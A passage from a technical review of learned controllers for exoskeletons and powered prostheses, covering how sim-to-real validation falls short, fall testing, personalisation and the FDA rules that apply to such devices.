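| Activity | Average energy saving | Range across people |
|---|---|---|
| Walking at 1.25 m/s | 24.3% | 19.9% to 30.8% |
| Running at 2 m/s | 13.1% | 7.6% to 20.8% |
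| Climbing stairs at 65 steps a minute | 15.4% | 8.7% to 25.7% |

Two of the researchers are co-inventors on intellectual property related to the controller. The savings are strong evidence that the controller helps healthy people in these activities, but only indirect evidence that the body model is accurate. A torque with roughly the right timing and direction can help even if the model has the wrong muscle strengths.

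*Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human–Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (Yuan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler body model with 26 muscles and applies the exoskeleton's torque directly to the hips. Compared with walking without the 5.94-kilogram device, eight healthy adults used 13.1 percent more energy when wearing it unpowered and 9.1 percent less when it assisted them. Their energy use with assistance was 19.7 percent lower than with the unpowered device.

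In the simulation, assistance reduced average activation across six muscle groups by 6.1 percent. This cannot be compared directly with the 19.7 percent figure for energy use, which is a different quantity. The unpowered device also made several simulated hip muscles work less, although real people wearing it used more energy. The two results may be compatible, because some simulated calf muscles worked harder, but Yuan and colleagues leave that to be tested with future muscle recordings.

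Ratnakumar and colleagues trained a controller for squatting by applying ideal torques at the hip and knee of a 304-muscle model. Five healthy adults tried the device, and one could not complete the assisted trial because of discomfort and poor fit. Compared with squatting without the device, the other four used 10.2 percent less energy on average, but individual results ranged from 26 percent less to 13 percent more.

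The squats also became shallower, with the average peak knee bend falling from 120 degrees without the device to 100 degrees with assistance. If the thigh and shin are each 42 centimetres long, the hip moves about 42 centimetres closer to the ankle in the deeper squat and 30 in the shallower one. This reduction of almost 30 percent could explain much or all of the energy saving. Ratnakumar and colleagues attribute the restricted movement mainly to the device's structure. A model that applies ideal torques leaves out that structure, so it could not have predicted the restriction or the discomfort.

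Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Speed-adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy Via Sim-to-real Reinforcement Learning*, trained a hip controller on a model of the wearer with 22 muscles that moved only forwards, backwards, up and down. In simulation, the controller's timing delivered more useful mechanical power than an existing controller's did. In tests on six able-bodied people, before any personal tuning, the average power was also higher, at 5.59 watts compared with 5.14. But three of the six received less power than with the existing controller, and one participant accounted for the higher average.

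### What a matching torque curve validates

Park, Song and Kang criticised the 2024 study by Luo and colleagues for not measuring the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and on a real person. They set out to measure part of it themselves. Their model has 90 muscles and no arms, with ideal hip torques of up to 12 newton-metres. It generates walking from goals instead of copying recorded movement, an approach called predictive simulation.

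They first trained a "teacher" network with full information about the simulated body, including muscle forces that no wearable sensor could measure. They then trained a "student" network to reproduce the teacher's torque from one signal, the forward and backward rotation speed of the thigh. They chose this signal by comparing simulated sensor readings with one person's readings during a minute of walking. The correlation between simulated and real readings was 0.55 for this signal and negative for the other two rotation signals.

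Five healthy people then wore the real exoskeleton at five speeds on level ground and on 5-degree slopes. The researchers compared its torque commands with the simulated ones over the stride. The correlation r measures how similar two curves are in shape, and a value of 1 means the shapes match perfectly.

| Terrain | Correlation between real and simulated torque |
|---|---|
| Downhill | 0.66 |
| Level | 0.83 |
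| Uphill | 0.98 |

To give a sense of these numbers, suppose two torque curves are identical sine waves that differ only in timing. Then

r = cos(360° × shift),

where the shift is a fraction of the stride. In a 1.1-second stride, a correlation of 0.98 corresponds to a shift of about 35 milliseconds, 0.83 to 104 and 0.66 to 149. The real curves also differ in shape, so these are not estimates of the actual delays, but they show that a correlation of 0.83 can hide a considerable timing error.

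The typical difference in size was 0.03 newton-metres per kilogram, or about 2 newton-metres for the 74.5-kilogram model. Part of this agreement follows from the method, because the software scaled each command to the wearer's body mass, so dividing by mass removes the differences between people.

A close match validates the path from the sensor through the network to the command. It shows that real thigh movements were similar enough to the simulated ones for the network to respond similarly. It does not validate the model's prediction of how the torque affects the wearer. A controller that ignored the body and replayed the same torque curve every stride would score close to 1 even if the torque made walking harder.

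Park, Song and Kang did not measure their participants' effort, and they say that the human trial was not a rigorous test of benefit. They did compare simulated unassisted walking with published human recordings. The typical error in the hip moment was 0.228 newton-metres per kilogram, or 17 newton-metres at the model's body mass, which is more than the exoskeleton's maximum torque. Assistance reduced simulated muscle activity by only 1.1 percent on level ground. Using the same body in the assisted and unassisted simulations cancels some of the model's error, but this may not be enough to reliably predict such a small reduction.

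*Exoskeleton Control through Learning to Reduce Biological Joint Moments in Simulations* (You and Zhou, 2026) compares torque curves without testing a device on anyone. Its 304-muscle model has hinge knees, ideal torques and exoskeleton joints rigidly aligned with the body's. The controller's input was Molinaro and colleagues' recordings of nine people. At 1.2 metres per second, the correlation between the controller's torque and the recorded joint moments was 0.92 at the hip but only 0.53 at the knee.

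The people in those recordings wore an unpowered exoskeleton, so the comparison could not show how they would have reacted to the torque. You and Zhou also found that delaying the torque by 50 to 150 milliseconds changed how much of its calculated power helped or resisted the joint. In the sine-wave example, timing differences of that size are compatible with correlations between 0.66 and 0.96.

### Different muscles can produce the same movement

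A model can reproduce a person's movement and still get the muscle forces wrong. If a knee needs a net straightening moment of 30 newton-metres, the front thigh muscles could supply all 30 while the hamstrings rest, or supply 50 while the hamstrings pull back with 20. The movement would be the same, but if both muscle groups act 4 centimetres from the joint, their combined force would be 750 newtons in the first case and 1,750 in the second. The leg would also be stiffer in the second case if the wearer tripped, so two models that make the same predictions for normal walking could predict different outcomes for a fall.

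Park, Song and Kang acknowledge that movement only weakly constrains the activity of individual muscles, and that training can produce implausible muscle patterns. To limit the possible patterns, they made the network activate leg muscles in fixed groups. They derived these groups from recordings of real walking, but estimated the muscle activity using another model, which assumes that people minimise effort. The grouping makes the patterns more plausible but does not test them directly.

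Measuring muscle activity with electrodes on the skin is a better test. Li and colleagues recorded two thigh muscles, and in several participants the activity of one hamstring did not change as the simulation had predicted. They concluded that more useful mechanical power does not necessarily mean less muscle activity. Skin electrodes reach only some muscles and do not directly measure force, but even a few electrodes can reveal that a model is wrong.

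Developers may reasonably accept some uncertainty about individual muscles if a device only needs to assist steady walking, because the joint's overall movement and moment matter most in that case. The uncertainty is more serious when the model must predict joint loads or the response to a sudden push.

### People move differently once assisted

A model fitted to unassisted walking may stop being accurate when the motor switches on. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, assistance increased the hip's range of motion from 44 to 62 degrees but hardly changed stride length or step rate. A simulation that kept the unassisted hip motion would have given the controller very different inputs.

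One solution is to let the simulated person adapt. Yuan and colleagues first trained the exoskeleton's controller with the simulated person's network frozen, then trained both together. Without the joint stage, the exoskeleton's torque stayed at its limit for most of the stride and reversed abruptly near the moment the foot left the ground, which they considered a safety concern. Modelling adaptation therefore improved the controller.

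Real people may not adapt the way the simulated wearer did. The joint stage took about 66 million steps. If each step lasted one 20-millisecond control cycle, the simulated wearer walked for roughly 370 hours, while the human participants had 10 minutes of practice with assistance. A short trial also provides little evidence of how wearer and controller adapt to each other over weeks.

### Healthy volunteers and patients

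Everyone who tested the simulation-trained devices described here was healthy or able-bodied. Luo and colleagues state that their controller does not directly apply to people with gait impairments or amputations, because these people move too differently. They believe that modelling those conditions could extend the method.

*Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers* covers both healthy and impaired gait. *Pathology-Informed Personalized Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-Stroke Gait Rehabilitation via Simulation-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* starts with healthy walking and alters it in simulation to resemble walking after a stroke. It then freezes most of the trained network and adjusts the final part using a few clinical samples.

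This is a sensible way to use scarce patient data, but the result depends on whether the alterations to the simulated body accurately represent the patient's condition. A stroke can cause stiffness and poorly timed muscle activity as well as weakness, and two people who walk at the same speed may have very different problems. A few clinical samples can correct the controller's output for the patients who provided them without correcting the simulated body that produced most of its training data.

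The mismatch is even larger for devices that carry paralysed people. *Comparison of the dynamics of exoskeletal-assisted and unassisted locomotion* (2023) describes a ReWalk exoskeleton simulator built from measurements of one able-bodied person who had learned to walk in the device. The measurements include muscle activity, joint movement and ground forces, which makes them useful for studying the machine. But an able-bodied person can support some weight and correct a bad step without meaning to, so a match with this person's data does not show that the simulator can predict what happens when the legs provide no help.

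### Walking on a prosthesis with two intact legs

Bypass adapters create a similar problem for prosthetic legs. They let developers test a new controller without first recruiting people with amputations, and Gehlhar and colleagues tested their prosthetic knee this way. The wearer still has the lower leg that the prosthesis is supposed to replace. In an 80-kilogram person, the lower leg and foot weigh about 5 kilograms. If a knee adapter holds them folded back about 45 centimetres from the hip, they add roughly

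5 × 0.45² ≈ 1 kg·m²

to the leg's moment of inertia. Accelerating the thigh at 10 radians per second squared then takes an extra 10 newton-metres at the hip.

A bypass wearer also has intact thigh muscles, no socket pressing on a residual limb, and no past experience of relying on a prosthesis. In the stumble tests by King and colleagues, two prosthesis users sometimes put the foot down while the powered knee was acting to lift it. They may have learned this response on knees that could not lift the foot. Someone with two intact legs has no such habit, so a bypass test could miss the conflict.

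Bypass tests are still useful for finding software faults and obviously uncomfortable torques before a person with an amputation uses the device. To find out how far the results apply to people with amputations, researchers would need to test the same controller on people with and without amputations and compare stumbles and muscle effort as well as joint angles.

### Falls cannot be collected freely

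The most useful data for a fall model would come from many real falls, but researchers cannot ethically let people fall without protection. As a compromise, they use harnesses and controlled disturbances. King and colleagues tripped prosthesis users who were wearing a harness, and Tagliaferri and Kang jerked a treadmill backward under people wearing ankle exoskeletons.

Tagliaferri and Kang built their simulated person from about two minutes of recordings of one volunteer. The model has 18 muscles and moves in two dimensions, with ideal torque at the ankles. They trained an exoskeleton controller on it and tested the controller on five other healthy adults. The main measure was the balance threshold, the belt movement at which a person fails to recover half the time. Stepping or uncrossing the arms counted as a failure.

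The simulation predicted that assistance would raise the threshold by 4 percent, but the measured increase was 11.8 percent, or 2.8 centimetres. Underestimating the benefit is a safe error, but the next error could be an overestimate. Tagliaferri and Kang suggest that the difference arose from the soft cuffs, which the model left out and which changed the sensor readings.

Body weight may also explain part of the difference. The motors could supply at most 16 newton-metres, which is 0.21 newton-metres per kilogram for the 74.5-kilogram model but 0.26 for the average participant, who weighed 61.3 kilograms. Lighter participants tended to benefit more.

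The trial of five people showed that the controller helped, but it was too small to establish that the prediction was wrong. The increase varied between people with a standard deviation of 1.7 centimetres, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.7 to 4.9 centimetres, or roughly 3 to 21 percent. That range includes the simulation's 4 percent, but it is too wide to judge how well the model predicted the benefit.

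The researchers also excluded from the training data trials in which the volunteer stepped or used their arms, as people do when they are losing their balance. The model therefore learned only from successful recoveries with the feet in place. The measured benefit applies only to standing still while a belt moves backward, and it does not validate predictions of falls during walking.

Larger trials would help, but researchers would need about 384 independent trips to estimate a 50 percent recovery rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. King and colleagues recorded 69 trials. Participants also learn what to expect when they are tripped repeatedly, which makes later trials less like a real accident.

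### Randomised bodies and digital twins

No single simulated body fits everyone, so developers can vary the body during training, a technique called domain randomisation. You and Zhou varied height from 1.55 to 1.94 metres and weight from 53.6 to 97.1 kilograms. Luo and colleagues also randomised properties of the simulated body, and consider this one reason their controller worked on different people.

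The method protects against differences that the developers thought to include. Suppose a model has ten uncertain properties, and the range chosen for each covers 95 percent of wearers. If the properties are independent, only about 60 percent of wearers (0.95<sup>10</sup>) fall within all ten ranges. Varying the strength of a knee modeled as a hinge also cannot make it slide. Training usually improves average performance, so a controller can score well even if it fails badly for a few unusual bodies.

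A digital twin, by contrast, is a model fitted to one person. Van der Kooij and colleagues argue that clinical validation and wide use of AI-controlled exoskeletons will require more accurate digital twins and richer data from individual patients. A clinic can measure limb lengths, weight and the strength of major muscle groups fairly easily. Reflexes, and the effort someone will make to avoid a fall, are much harder to measure. A twin can therefore match a patient's normal walking even when it represents their reflexes or effort incorrectly, and it may become outdated as the patient recovers or tires.

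The stability basins of Holmes and colleagues successfully predicted failed attempts to stand up. This is better evidence for predicting loss of balance than any of the torque comparisons, even though their model contains no muscles. A more modest way to validate a model of the wearer would be to repeat the experiment with patients wearing the device. A harness would catch patients when their attempts failed, and the developer could set aside some of those attempts only for testing the model. The result would apply to one movement and one device, but the experiment would directly test a prediction that matters for safety.

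## How personalisation changes what has to be certified

Personalisation means fitting a controller to one wearer. It complicates certification, in which an independent body accepts evidence that a device is safe enough for a stated use. The controller the wearer takes home may differ from the one the manufacturer tested, so the manufacturer also has to explain why the evidence still applies.

How hard that is depends on what the fitting changes. Four different practices go by the name of personalisation:

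| Practice | What changes | What stays fixed | What a developer can test beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing settings at a fitting | A few settings, once | The control law and the range of each setting | Any setting in the range |
| Optimising settings while the person walks | The same kind of settings, many times in a session | The control law, the ranges and the search rule | The ranges and the search rule, but not the path the search takes with a new wearer |
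| Retraining on the wearer's data | The weights | The network's structure, the training procedure and any output limits | The procedure, on earlier wearers |
| Continual adaptation | Weights or settings, during daily use | The update rule and any output limits | The update rule, because there is never a final controller |

### Settings chosen at a fitting

Tuning a prosthesis by hand for each wearer is slow and may be inaccurate, according to *Human-prosthesis cooperation*. In one approach to a powered knee-ankle prosthesis, clinicians had to adjust 24 of its 140 parameters for every user, which took up to five hours.

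The number of settings also limits how thoroughly a manufacturer can test them. Össur's Power Knee gives prosthetists four main settings for walking, such as how far the knee bends in swing. With 11 levels each, these settings have 11<sup>4</sup> = 14,641 combinations, and a test rig could run them all. Twenty-four parameters with only three levels each would have about 282 billion combinations, too many to test.

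Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions*, automated this kind of fitting. A laptop compared the knee's largest and smallest bend in stance and in swing with four target angles, and adjusted the settings every six strides. Each setting ran from 0 to 1 and could change by at most 0.15 at a time. The team left Össur's control software for the knee unchanged. The rule for choosing the adjustments came from reinforcement learning on 150 adjustments made while a different person walked on a treadmill.

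Three able-bodied people then walked back and forth along a 5-metre walkway, wearing the knee on a bypass adapter. One of them did a second trial with different targets. All four trials reached their targets within 8 to 18 adjustments, or 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking, and the average errors in the four angles fell by 64 to 90 percent.

Nobody fell, but one participant stumbled early in both of his trials. Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues take the tuning's quick recovery as a sign that their method is robust. For certification, it matters more that he stumbled although every setting was within the range available to prosthetists. The trials do not show whether the settings, the changes between them or the unfamiliar leg caused the stumbles, but limiting settings to a permitted range is clearly not enough to prevent them.

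### Searching for settings during a walk

Human-in-the-loop optimisation repeatedly tries settings on a person, measures the response and uses the results to choose the next settings. *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton* (2026) calls it the standard way to personalise wearable robots. The usual measure is the energy a person uses, which researchers estimate from breathing during several minutes of steady treadmill walking.

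The outdoor exoskeleton experiment mentioned in the first section did not use the breathing equipment. In *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) trained a simple statistical model on recordings of people walking under about 3,600 assistance conditions. The model compares two torque patterns and estimates from the ankle's motion which one requires less energy from the wearer. In the laboratory, it took 32 minutes to find settings as good as those from breathing measurements, a quarter of the time those measurements took.

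In a study by Slade and colleagues, ten people wore an ankle exoskeleton outdoors for an hour while it tuned itself. Their personal settings improved speed and energy use about twice as much as a generic pattern did. But the generic pattern came from treadmill walking, and the researchers say it might have done better with settings averaged from outdoor walking.

The basic shape of the torque curve stayed fixed, and the motor could supply at most 54 newton-metres. Several participants' settings ended up at that maximum. An optimiser will often push a device towards the edge of its permitted range, so safety tests should concentrate there. The model also favoured later and larger torques, and its goal did not include balance. *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization* argues for optimising a combination of goals, and balance could be one of them. But an optimiser may give up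 some balance for a large enough energy saving, whereas a safety constraint must hold however large the saving is.

Personalising by this method does not always help. Welker, Voloshina and colleagues (2021), in *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, tried it on five people with below-knee amputations, using five types of controller. In eight comparisons with generic settings, energy use was lower with the optimised settings three times and higher five times, ranging from 3.5 percent lower to 9.1 percent higher. In one comparison, the participant spent ten minutes with each setting instead of two, and still used 7.2 percent more energy with the optimised settings.

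Christou, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop Optimisation in Robot-assisted Gait Training*, had six healthy people walk with 70 combinations of exoskeleton stiffness over two days. The search for the best combination appeared to settle on a different one for each person, but these combinations had no measurable effect on how well people followed the intended movement. The fact that a search settles on a combination for each person is therefore not evidence of a benefit that would justify the extra work of certification.

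### Reinforcement learning on a prosthetic knee

A prosthetic knee is a riskier place to experiment, because the wearer stands on it. Yue Wen, Jennie Si, Helen Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune a research knee that acts like a spring and damper:

τ = K(θ<sub>e</sub> − θ) − Cω

The stiffness K, the resting angle θ<sub>e</sub> and the damping C each have a separate value in each of four phases of the stride, giving 12 parameters. NC State's *Reinforcement Learning Expedites 'Tuning' of Robotic Prosthetics* describes the first experiment, in which one able-bodied person and one person with an amputation reached the target knee motion after an average of 300 strides, or 10 minutes.

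The group's later paper, *Towards Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2020), describes a faster method and its safety limits. Every trial began with settings that let the person walk without holding a handrail. The software updated the settings every four strides and capped the size of each change. If the knee's peak angle in any phase was more than 12 degrees from its target, the software restored the starting settings.

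Two able-bodied people and two people with above-knee amputations took part. The software needed 28 to 43 updates when it started with a tuning rule already trained on the same person's data, and 53 to 126 when it started with a random rule.

The limits mattered most when the researchers took a rule trained on an able-bodied person and used it on a man with an amputation. The errors repeatedly grew to the 12-degree limit, and each time the settings went back to their starting values. The tuning succeeded after about nine minutes, once the software had retrained part of the rule three times on his own walking. The reset kept the search from moving further from good settings, but it responds only to a peak that the knee has already reached, and a single bad stride can be enough to cause a fall.

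Li, Wen and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned rule can end up from the best one. With ξ as the largest error in the method's estimates of long-run cost and α as the weight it gives to future costs, the gap is eventually at most

2αξ / (1 − α)².

With α set to 0.9, the gap can be up to 180 times ξ. The rule may settle or keep oscillating within that bound. The bound applies to a cost calculated from knee angles and timing, so it does not limit the chance of a fall. The proof also treats the person and prosthesis as a system whose behaviour does not change, although a real wearer learns.

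### Retraining on the wearer's own data

Retraining a network changes its outputs for all movements, including those missing from the new data. The benefit can still be large, as the earlier study of stroke survivors showed. The developer can freeze the retrained network and test it on recordings from the same person that were not used in retraining, but has to redo any proof about its outputs.

In the Power Knee trials, one participant had not reached the targets after 12 adjustments, so the software retrained the tuning rule by updating its weights with his data. On the next six adjustments, the new weights predicted the cost of each change with 47 percent less error than the old ones, and the trial then succeeded. Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues acknowledge that six data points are very few. The tuning rule is not a neural network, and its weights could affect the wearer only through the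 four bounded settings. Retraining a network that commands torque directly would have no such protection unless the designer added it.

### A classifier that keeps learning

Muscle signals drift, so a classifier that never changes can become less safe over time. Liu, Zhang and Huang (2017), in *An Adaptive Classification Strategy for Reliable Locomotion Mode Recognition*, tested one that retrains itself. It uses muscle signals and a load sensor to tell apart level walking, ramps up and down, and stairs up and down. For each decision, it computes the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

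E = −Σ p<sub>k</sub> ln p<sub>k</sub>

where p<sub>k</sub> is the probability it gives to activity k. Probabilities of 0.9 for one activity and 0.025 for each of the others give an entropy of 0.46. With 0.8 and 0.05, it is 0.78. The software treats decisions below 0.6 as correct, adds their data to the training set and retrains after each trial.

One man with an above-knee amputation alternated between this classifier and a fixed one, doing ten trials with each without being told which was which. The classifier's decisions controlled the powered knee, and he pressed a button whenever he felt unstable. Halfway through, he took the socket off and put it back on, and the researchers warmed the room from 19 to 23 °C.

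| | Adaptive | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the last trial | 94.3% | 82.4% |
| Missed changes of activity | 2 | 7 |
| Times he felt unstable because of an error | 0 | 4 |

Both classifiers dropped below 90 percent in the first trial after the break, and the adaptive classifier's only two missed changes happened in that trial. Recovery took up to five trials, or about 25 minutes. An adaptive controller therefore still needs protection until it has adapted.

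The results come from one man on one day, but they are a good reason not to assume that a classifier's performance stays fixed when its weights do. Adaptation is also risky, because a classifier that is confidently wrong learns from its own mistake. Daily use could also unbalance the training data, since it consists mostly of level walking. The initial training set contained about four minutes of each activity, so stair climbing made up a fifth of it. Adding two hours of level walking would reduce that share to about 3 percent. Liu, Zhang and Huang leave open how well the method would handle this imbalance, and they did not limit how much the training set could grow.

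### When wearer and controller both learn

Co-adaptation means that the wearer and the controller each change in response to the other. In NC State's account of the first knee experiment, Si said that neither classical control design nor existing reinforcement-learning robots offered a ready solution to it.

Two learners can be stable separately and unstable together. Suppose a knee bends 10 degrees too little in swing, and after each stride the wearer corrects 1.2 times the error while the controller corrects 0.9 times the error. If only the wearer adapts, the error goes from 10 to −2 to 0.4 degrees. If only the controller adapts, it goes from 10 to 1 to 0.1. If both adapt at once, each new error is

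(1 − 1.2 − 0.9) × the old error = −1.1 × the old error,

so it goes from 10 to −11 to 12.1 and keeps growing. Making the controller learn slowly prevents this. With a correction of 0.1 instead of 0.9, the factor becomes −0.3 and the error dies away.

The wearer and the controller can also work against each other while the knee angle stays steady. Suppose the wearer wants the knee to bend 55 degrees, the controller's target is 65, and each corrects half of the difference between the actual angle and its own target. The knee then bends a steady 60 degrees, but on every stride the wearer contributes 2.5 degrees less and the motor 2.5 degrees more, until one of them reaches its limit. A test that measured only the knee angle would miss this, so certification tests should also record how hard the motor and the muscles are working.

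Real wearers are more complex than this, but the experiments suggest that their adaptation matters. Welker and colleagues think their method probably failed because of how people with amputations adapt, learn or choose what to aim for. Christou and colleagues likewise suggest that adaptation and natural variation may outweigh the benefit of personal settings. They point out that standard Bayesian optimisation, one of the two common search methods, assumes that a person's response to a setting stays the same, but fatigue and learning can change it.

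*The impact of gait pattern personalization*, a pilot study with healthy people, found minimal differences between ratings of personalised, standard and random walking patterns in an exoskeleton. Participants generally rated the last pattern they tried as more comfortable and natural than the first, whichever it was. If ratings are higher after personalisation than before, the improvement could therefore come from practice rather than from the controller.

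Even the movement a controller is trained to produce can change during use. In *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Automatic Impedance Control of a Robotic Knee Prosthesis*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a prosthetic knee to copy the wearer's other knee, and tested this in simulation and on two able-bodied people. This method removes the need to choose a target by hand, but if a wearer starts to limp on the intact side, the prosthesis could learn to copy the limp.

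### How many clean steps are enough

The 3/n rule applied earlier to the ABLE trial also works for steps. If each step has an independent probability p of causing harm, the limit comes from setting the chance of n clean steps, (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, to 5 percent:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A wearer who walks 5,000 steps a day takes 1.825 million a year. To show that fewer than one step a year is harmful, a developer needs 3 × 1.825 million ≈ 5.5 million steps without harm, which would take this wearer three years. If one harmful step occurs during the test, the developer needs about 8.7 million steps in total.

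The ten minutes of walking in the first knee experiment came to 300 strides, or 600 steps. Even if none of those steps caused trouble, the upper limit on the rate of harmful steps would be 0.5 percent, or 25 harmful steps a day. A developer would need more than 9,000 such sessions to reach 5.5 million steps. Huang said after the experiment that control errors could cause stumbles and falls, and that showing safety would take more testing.

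If a controller's weights change every week, the count of steps without harm restarts from zero after each update, unless the developer can show that the new controller behaves enough like the old one. A week of 35,000 steps without harm shows only that the rate is below about three harmful steps a week, so one wearer's steps would never provide enough evidence on their own.

Pooling data from many wearers helps less than the number of steps suggests. If 100 people each walk 55,000 steps over 11 days without harm, using their own personalised controllers, the total is 5.5 million steps. But the sample contains only 100 controllers, so the results are still compatible with up to 3 percent of personalised controllers causing harm within 11 days of walking.

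### Certifying a range or a procedure

One answer is to certify an envelope, a range of settings in which every combination is acceptable. This suits fittings and human-in-the-loop optimisation, which change only a few numbers in a fixed formula. In the spring-and-damper knee, for example, if K is at most 3 newton-metres per degree and the joint is never more than 20 degrees from its resting angle, the spring produces at most 60 newton-metres. Limits that clip the controller's output also still hold after retraining, because they do not depend on the weights.

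The envelope has to be safe even at its most dangerous combination of settings, so making it wide enough for everyone may require lower limits than some wearers would like. It also has to cover changes between settings. Stiffening a stretched spring adds energy, so the device should change settings only at suitable moments and by small amounts. The stumbles on the Power Knee suggest that each new wearer still needs supervised practice.

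A second answer is to certify the update procedure. For example, the device could start from a tested controller, limit the size of each change, test the updated version on recordings not used for training, and return to the last accepted version if the updated one fails. Regulators also have legal rules on which changes to an approved device need a new review. The procedure used by Li, Wen and colleagues already starts from a tested controller, limits each change and includes a reset.

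Suitable test recordings are hard to obtain for an adaptive classifier. If the manufacturer made them before the electrodes shifted, an update that fits the new signals might do worse on the old recordings, and the test would reject a useful change. New recordings avoid this problem, but someone has to label them correctly, and the classifier's own labels cannot serve as an independent check. Certifying an update procedure is therefore much easier for a supervised session in a clinic than for a prosthetic leg that retrains itself at home.

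### A leg without personal tuning

A manufacturer can avoid these problems by giving everyone the same weights. The task-agnostic exoskeleton controller of Molinaro and colleagues needed no data from the people who tested it. Shim and colleagues tried this approach on a powered knee-ankle prosthesis, where an error matters more. They trained their networks on about 29,700 stance phases and 29,300 swing phases from 18 people with above-knee amputations, covering level ground, ramps and stairs. Three able-bodied people wearing bypass adapters and one person with an amputation then used the leg on all three types of terrain.

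The researchers compared the networks with a hand-written finite-state controller at a walking speed of 0.5 metres per second. They first fed the networks sensor recordings made while the finite-state controller was driving the leg, then let the networks drive the leg. The table gives the agreement with the finite-state controller as R², where 1 is a perfect match.

| Quantity | Offline, on recordings | In real time |
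|---|---|---|
| Knee angle | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Ankle angle | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Knee torque | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Ankle torque | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The typical error in ankle torque rose from 0.047 newton-metres per kilogram offline to 0.112 in real time, or from about 4 to 9 newton-metres for an 80-kilogram wearer. Shim and colleagues attribute this increase to feedback. In real time, a small error changes the leg's motion, which becomes the network's next input, and the errors build up. A manufacturer could not certify this controller on accurate offline results alone.

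The knee torque matched just as poorly offline, so this mismatch has a different cause. Late in stance, the network applied a torque that bent the knee, which the finite-state controller did not do. Clinicians and researchers had tuned the size and timing of this torque for each person in the training data, and the network appears to have learned something like the average. The network needed no tuning for new wearers, but it had learned from inconsistent tuning across 18 people.

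Fixed weights also produced different behaviour in different people. In the training data, peak ankle torque rose with walking speed, by about 31 newton-metres between 0.4 and 0.8 metres per second for an 80-kilogram person. For the one participant new to the device, peak torque fell with speed, at a rate equivalent to about 15 newton-metres over the same range. The network set this torque mainly from one load-cell signal, and the newcomer loaded the leg in an unusual way.

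Still, when everyone has the same weights, every wearer's steps are evidence about the same network. A thousand people walking 5,000 steps a day would produce 5.5 million steps in little more than a day, although a developer would still need to check whether the network serves some groups of wearers badly. For a powered leg, the easiest approach to defend at present is a fixed network with a few settings a clinician can adjust within tested limits. Shim and colleagues' prosthesis is already close to this, because they adjusted its added damping for each wearer's comfort.

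## What regulators require and what a safety case would contain

The evidence a manufacturer must provide before selling a learned controller depends more on the type of device and the country than on the controller itself. Neither the United States nor the European Union has rules specific to neural networks in wearable robots. General medical device law applies, and in some cases it requires no outside review.

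### Device classes in the United States

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices need only meet general controls, such as registration and honest labelling. Class II devices must usually also meet special controls written for their type. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must show that the device itself is safe and effective. Most Class II devices go through a less demanding procedure, the 510(k) premarket notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate.

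An artificial knee, ankle or powered hand sold as a component is a Class I device, according to eCFR's *External limb prosthetic component*. It needs no 510(k) and is exempt from the FDA's quality-system rules, except those on records and complaints. A preassembled leg prosthesis is Class II but also needs no 510(k), according to the copy of the rule in CustomsMobile's *External assembled lower limb prosthesis*. The maker of a powered knee can therefore usually replace a finite-state machine with a neural network without first seeking FDA clearance.

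A device loses the exemption if it has a new intended use or relies on a different fundamental technology from others of its type. The regulation gives the example of a surgical instrument that cuts with a laser instead of a blade. The regulation does not mention neural networks, and a manufacturer could argue that learned and conventional controllers are both just software that commands a motor.

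Powered exoskeletons for paralysed or weakened legs are in Class II and need a 510(k), so they face stricter rules than prosthetic knees. For many users it should be the reverse, because a wrong torque is usually more dangerous in a prosthetic knee than in an exoskeleton on a leg that still works. The prosthesis rules date from 1983, before artificial knees had microprocessors. The exoskeleton rule covers only prescription devices, so it does not apply to models sold to hikers.

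### Nine risks and one sentence about software

The exoskeleton rule began with the ReWalk, whose maker asked the FDA in 2013 to put it in Class II. The FDA agreed in 2014, and its order, published in the Federal Register (2015), lists nine risks and the measures manufacturers must take against each.

| Risk | Required measures |
|---|---|
| Instability, falls and resulting injuries | Clinical tests, training, labelling, software checks, and eight kinds of engineering test or design check |
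| Bruises, abrasions, pressure sores and soft-tissue injury | Clinical tests, training, labelling |
| Changes in blood pressure and heart rate | Clinical tests, training, labelling |
| Reaction of the skin or other tissue to the materials | Biocompatibility assessment |
| Premature battery failure | Battery tests, labelling |
| Interference with other electrical equipment | Electromagnetic tests, labelling |
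| Burns and electric shock | Electrical and thermal tests, labelling |
| Malfunction that stops or moves the device unexpectedly | Clinical tests, training, labelling, software checks, and seven kinds of engineering test |
| Mistakes by the user | Clinical tests, training, labelling |

The special control on software is one sentence requiring appropriate verification, validation and hazard analysis. The order requires clinical tests to reflect the supervision, obstacles and terrain of the intended use, but it sets no maximum fall rate or minimum number of participants for those tests.

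Another control requires simulated-use tests of the device's commands and safeguards under worst-case conditions. An engineer can often find the worst case for a finite-state machine by reading its rules, but finding it for a neural network is a research problem. The search for natural movements that make a robot fail is one attempt to solve it. A manufacturer could meet the control by testing the device with a worn battery and the heaviest permitted wearer, without testing the movement that the network handles worst.

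### Changing a controller after clearance

A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so a controller that retrains itself for each wearer could require one repeatedly. In 2022, Congress authorized an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

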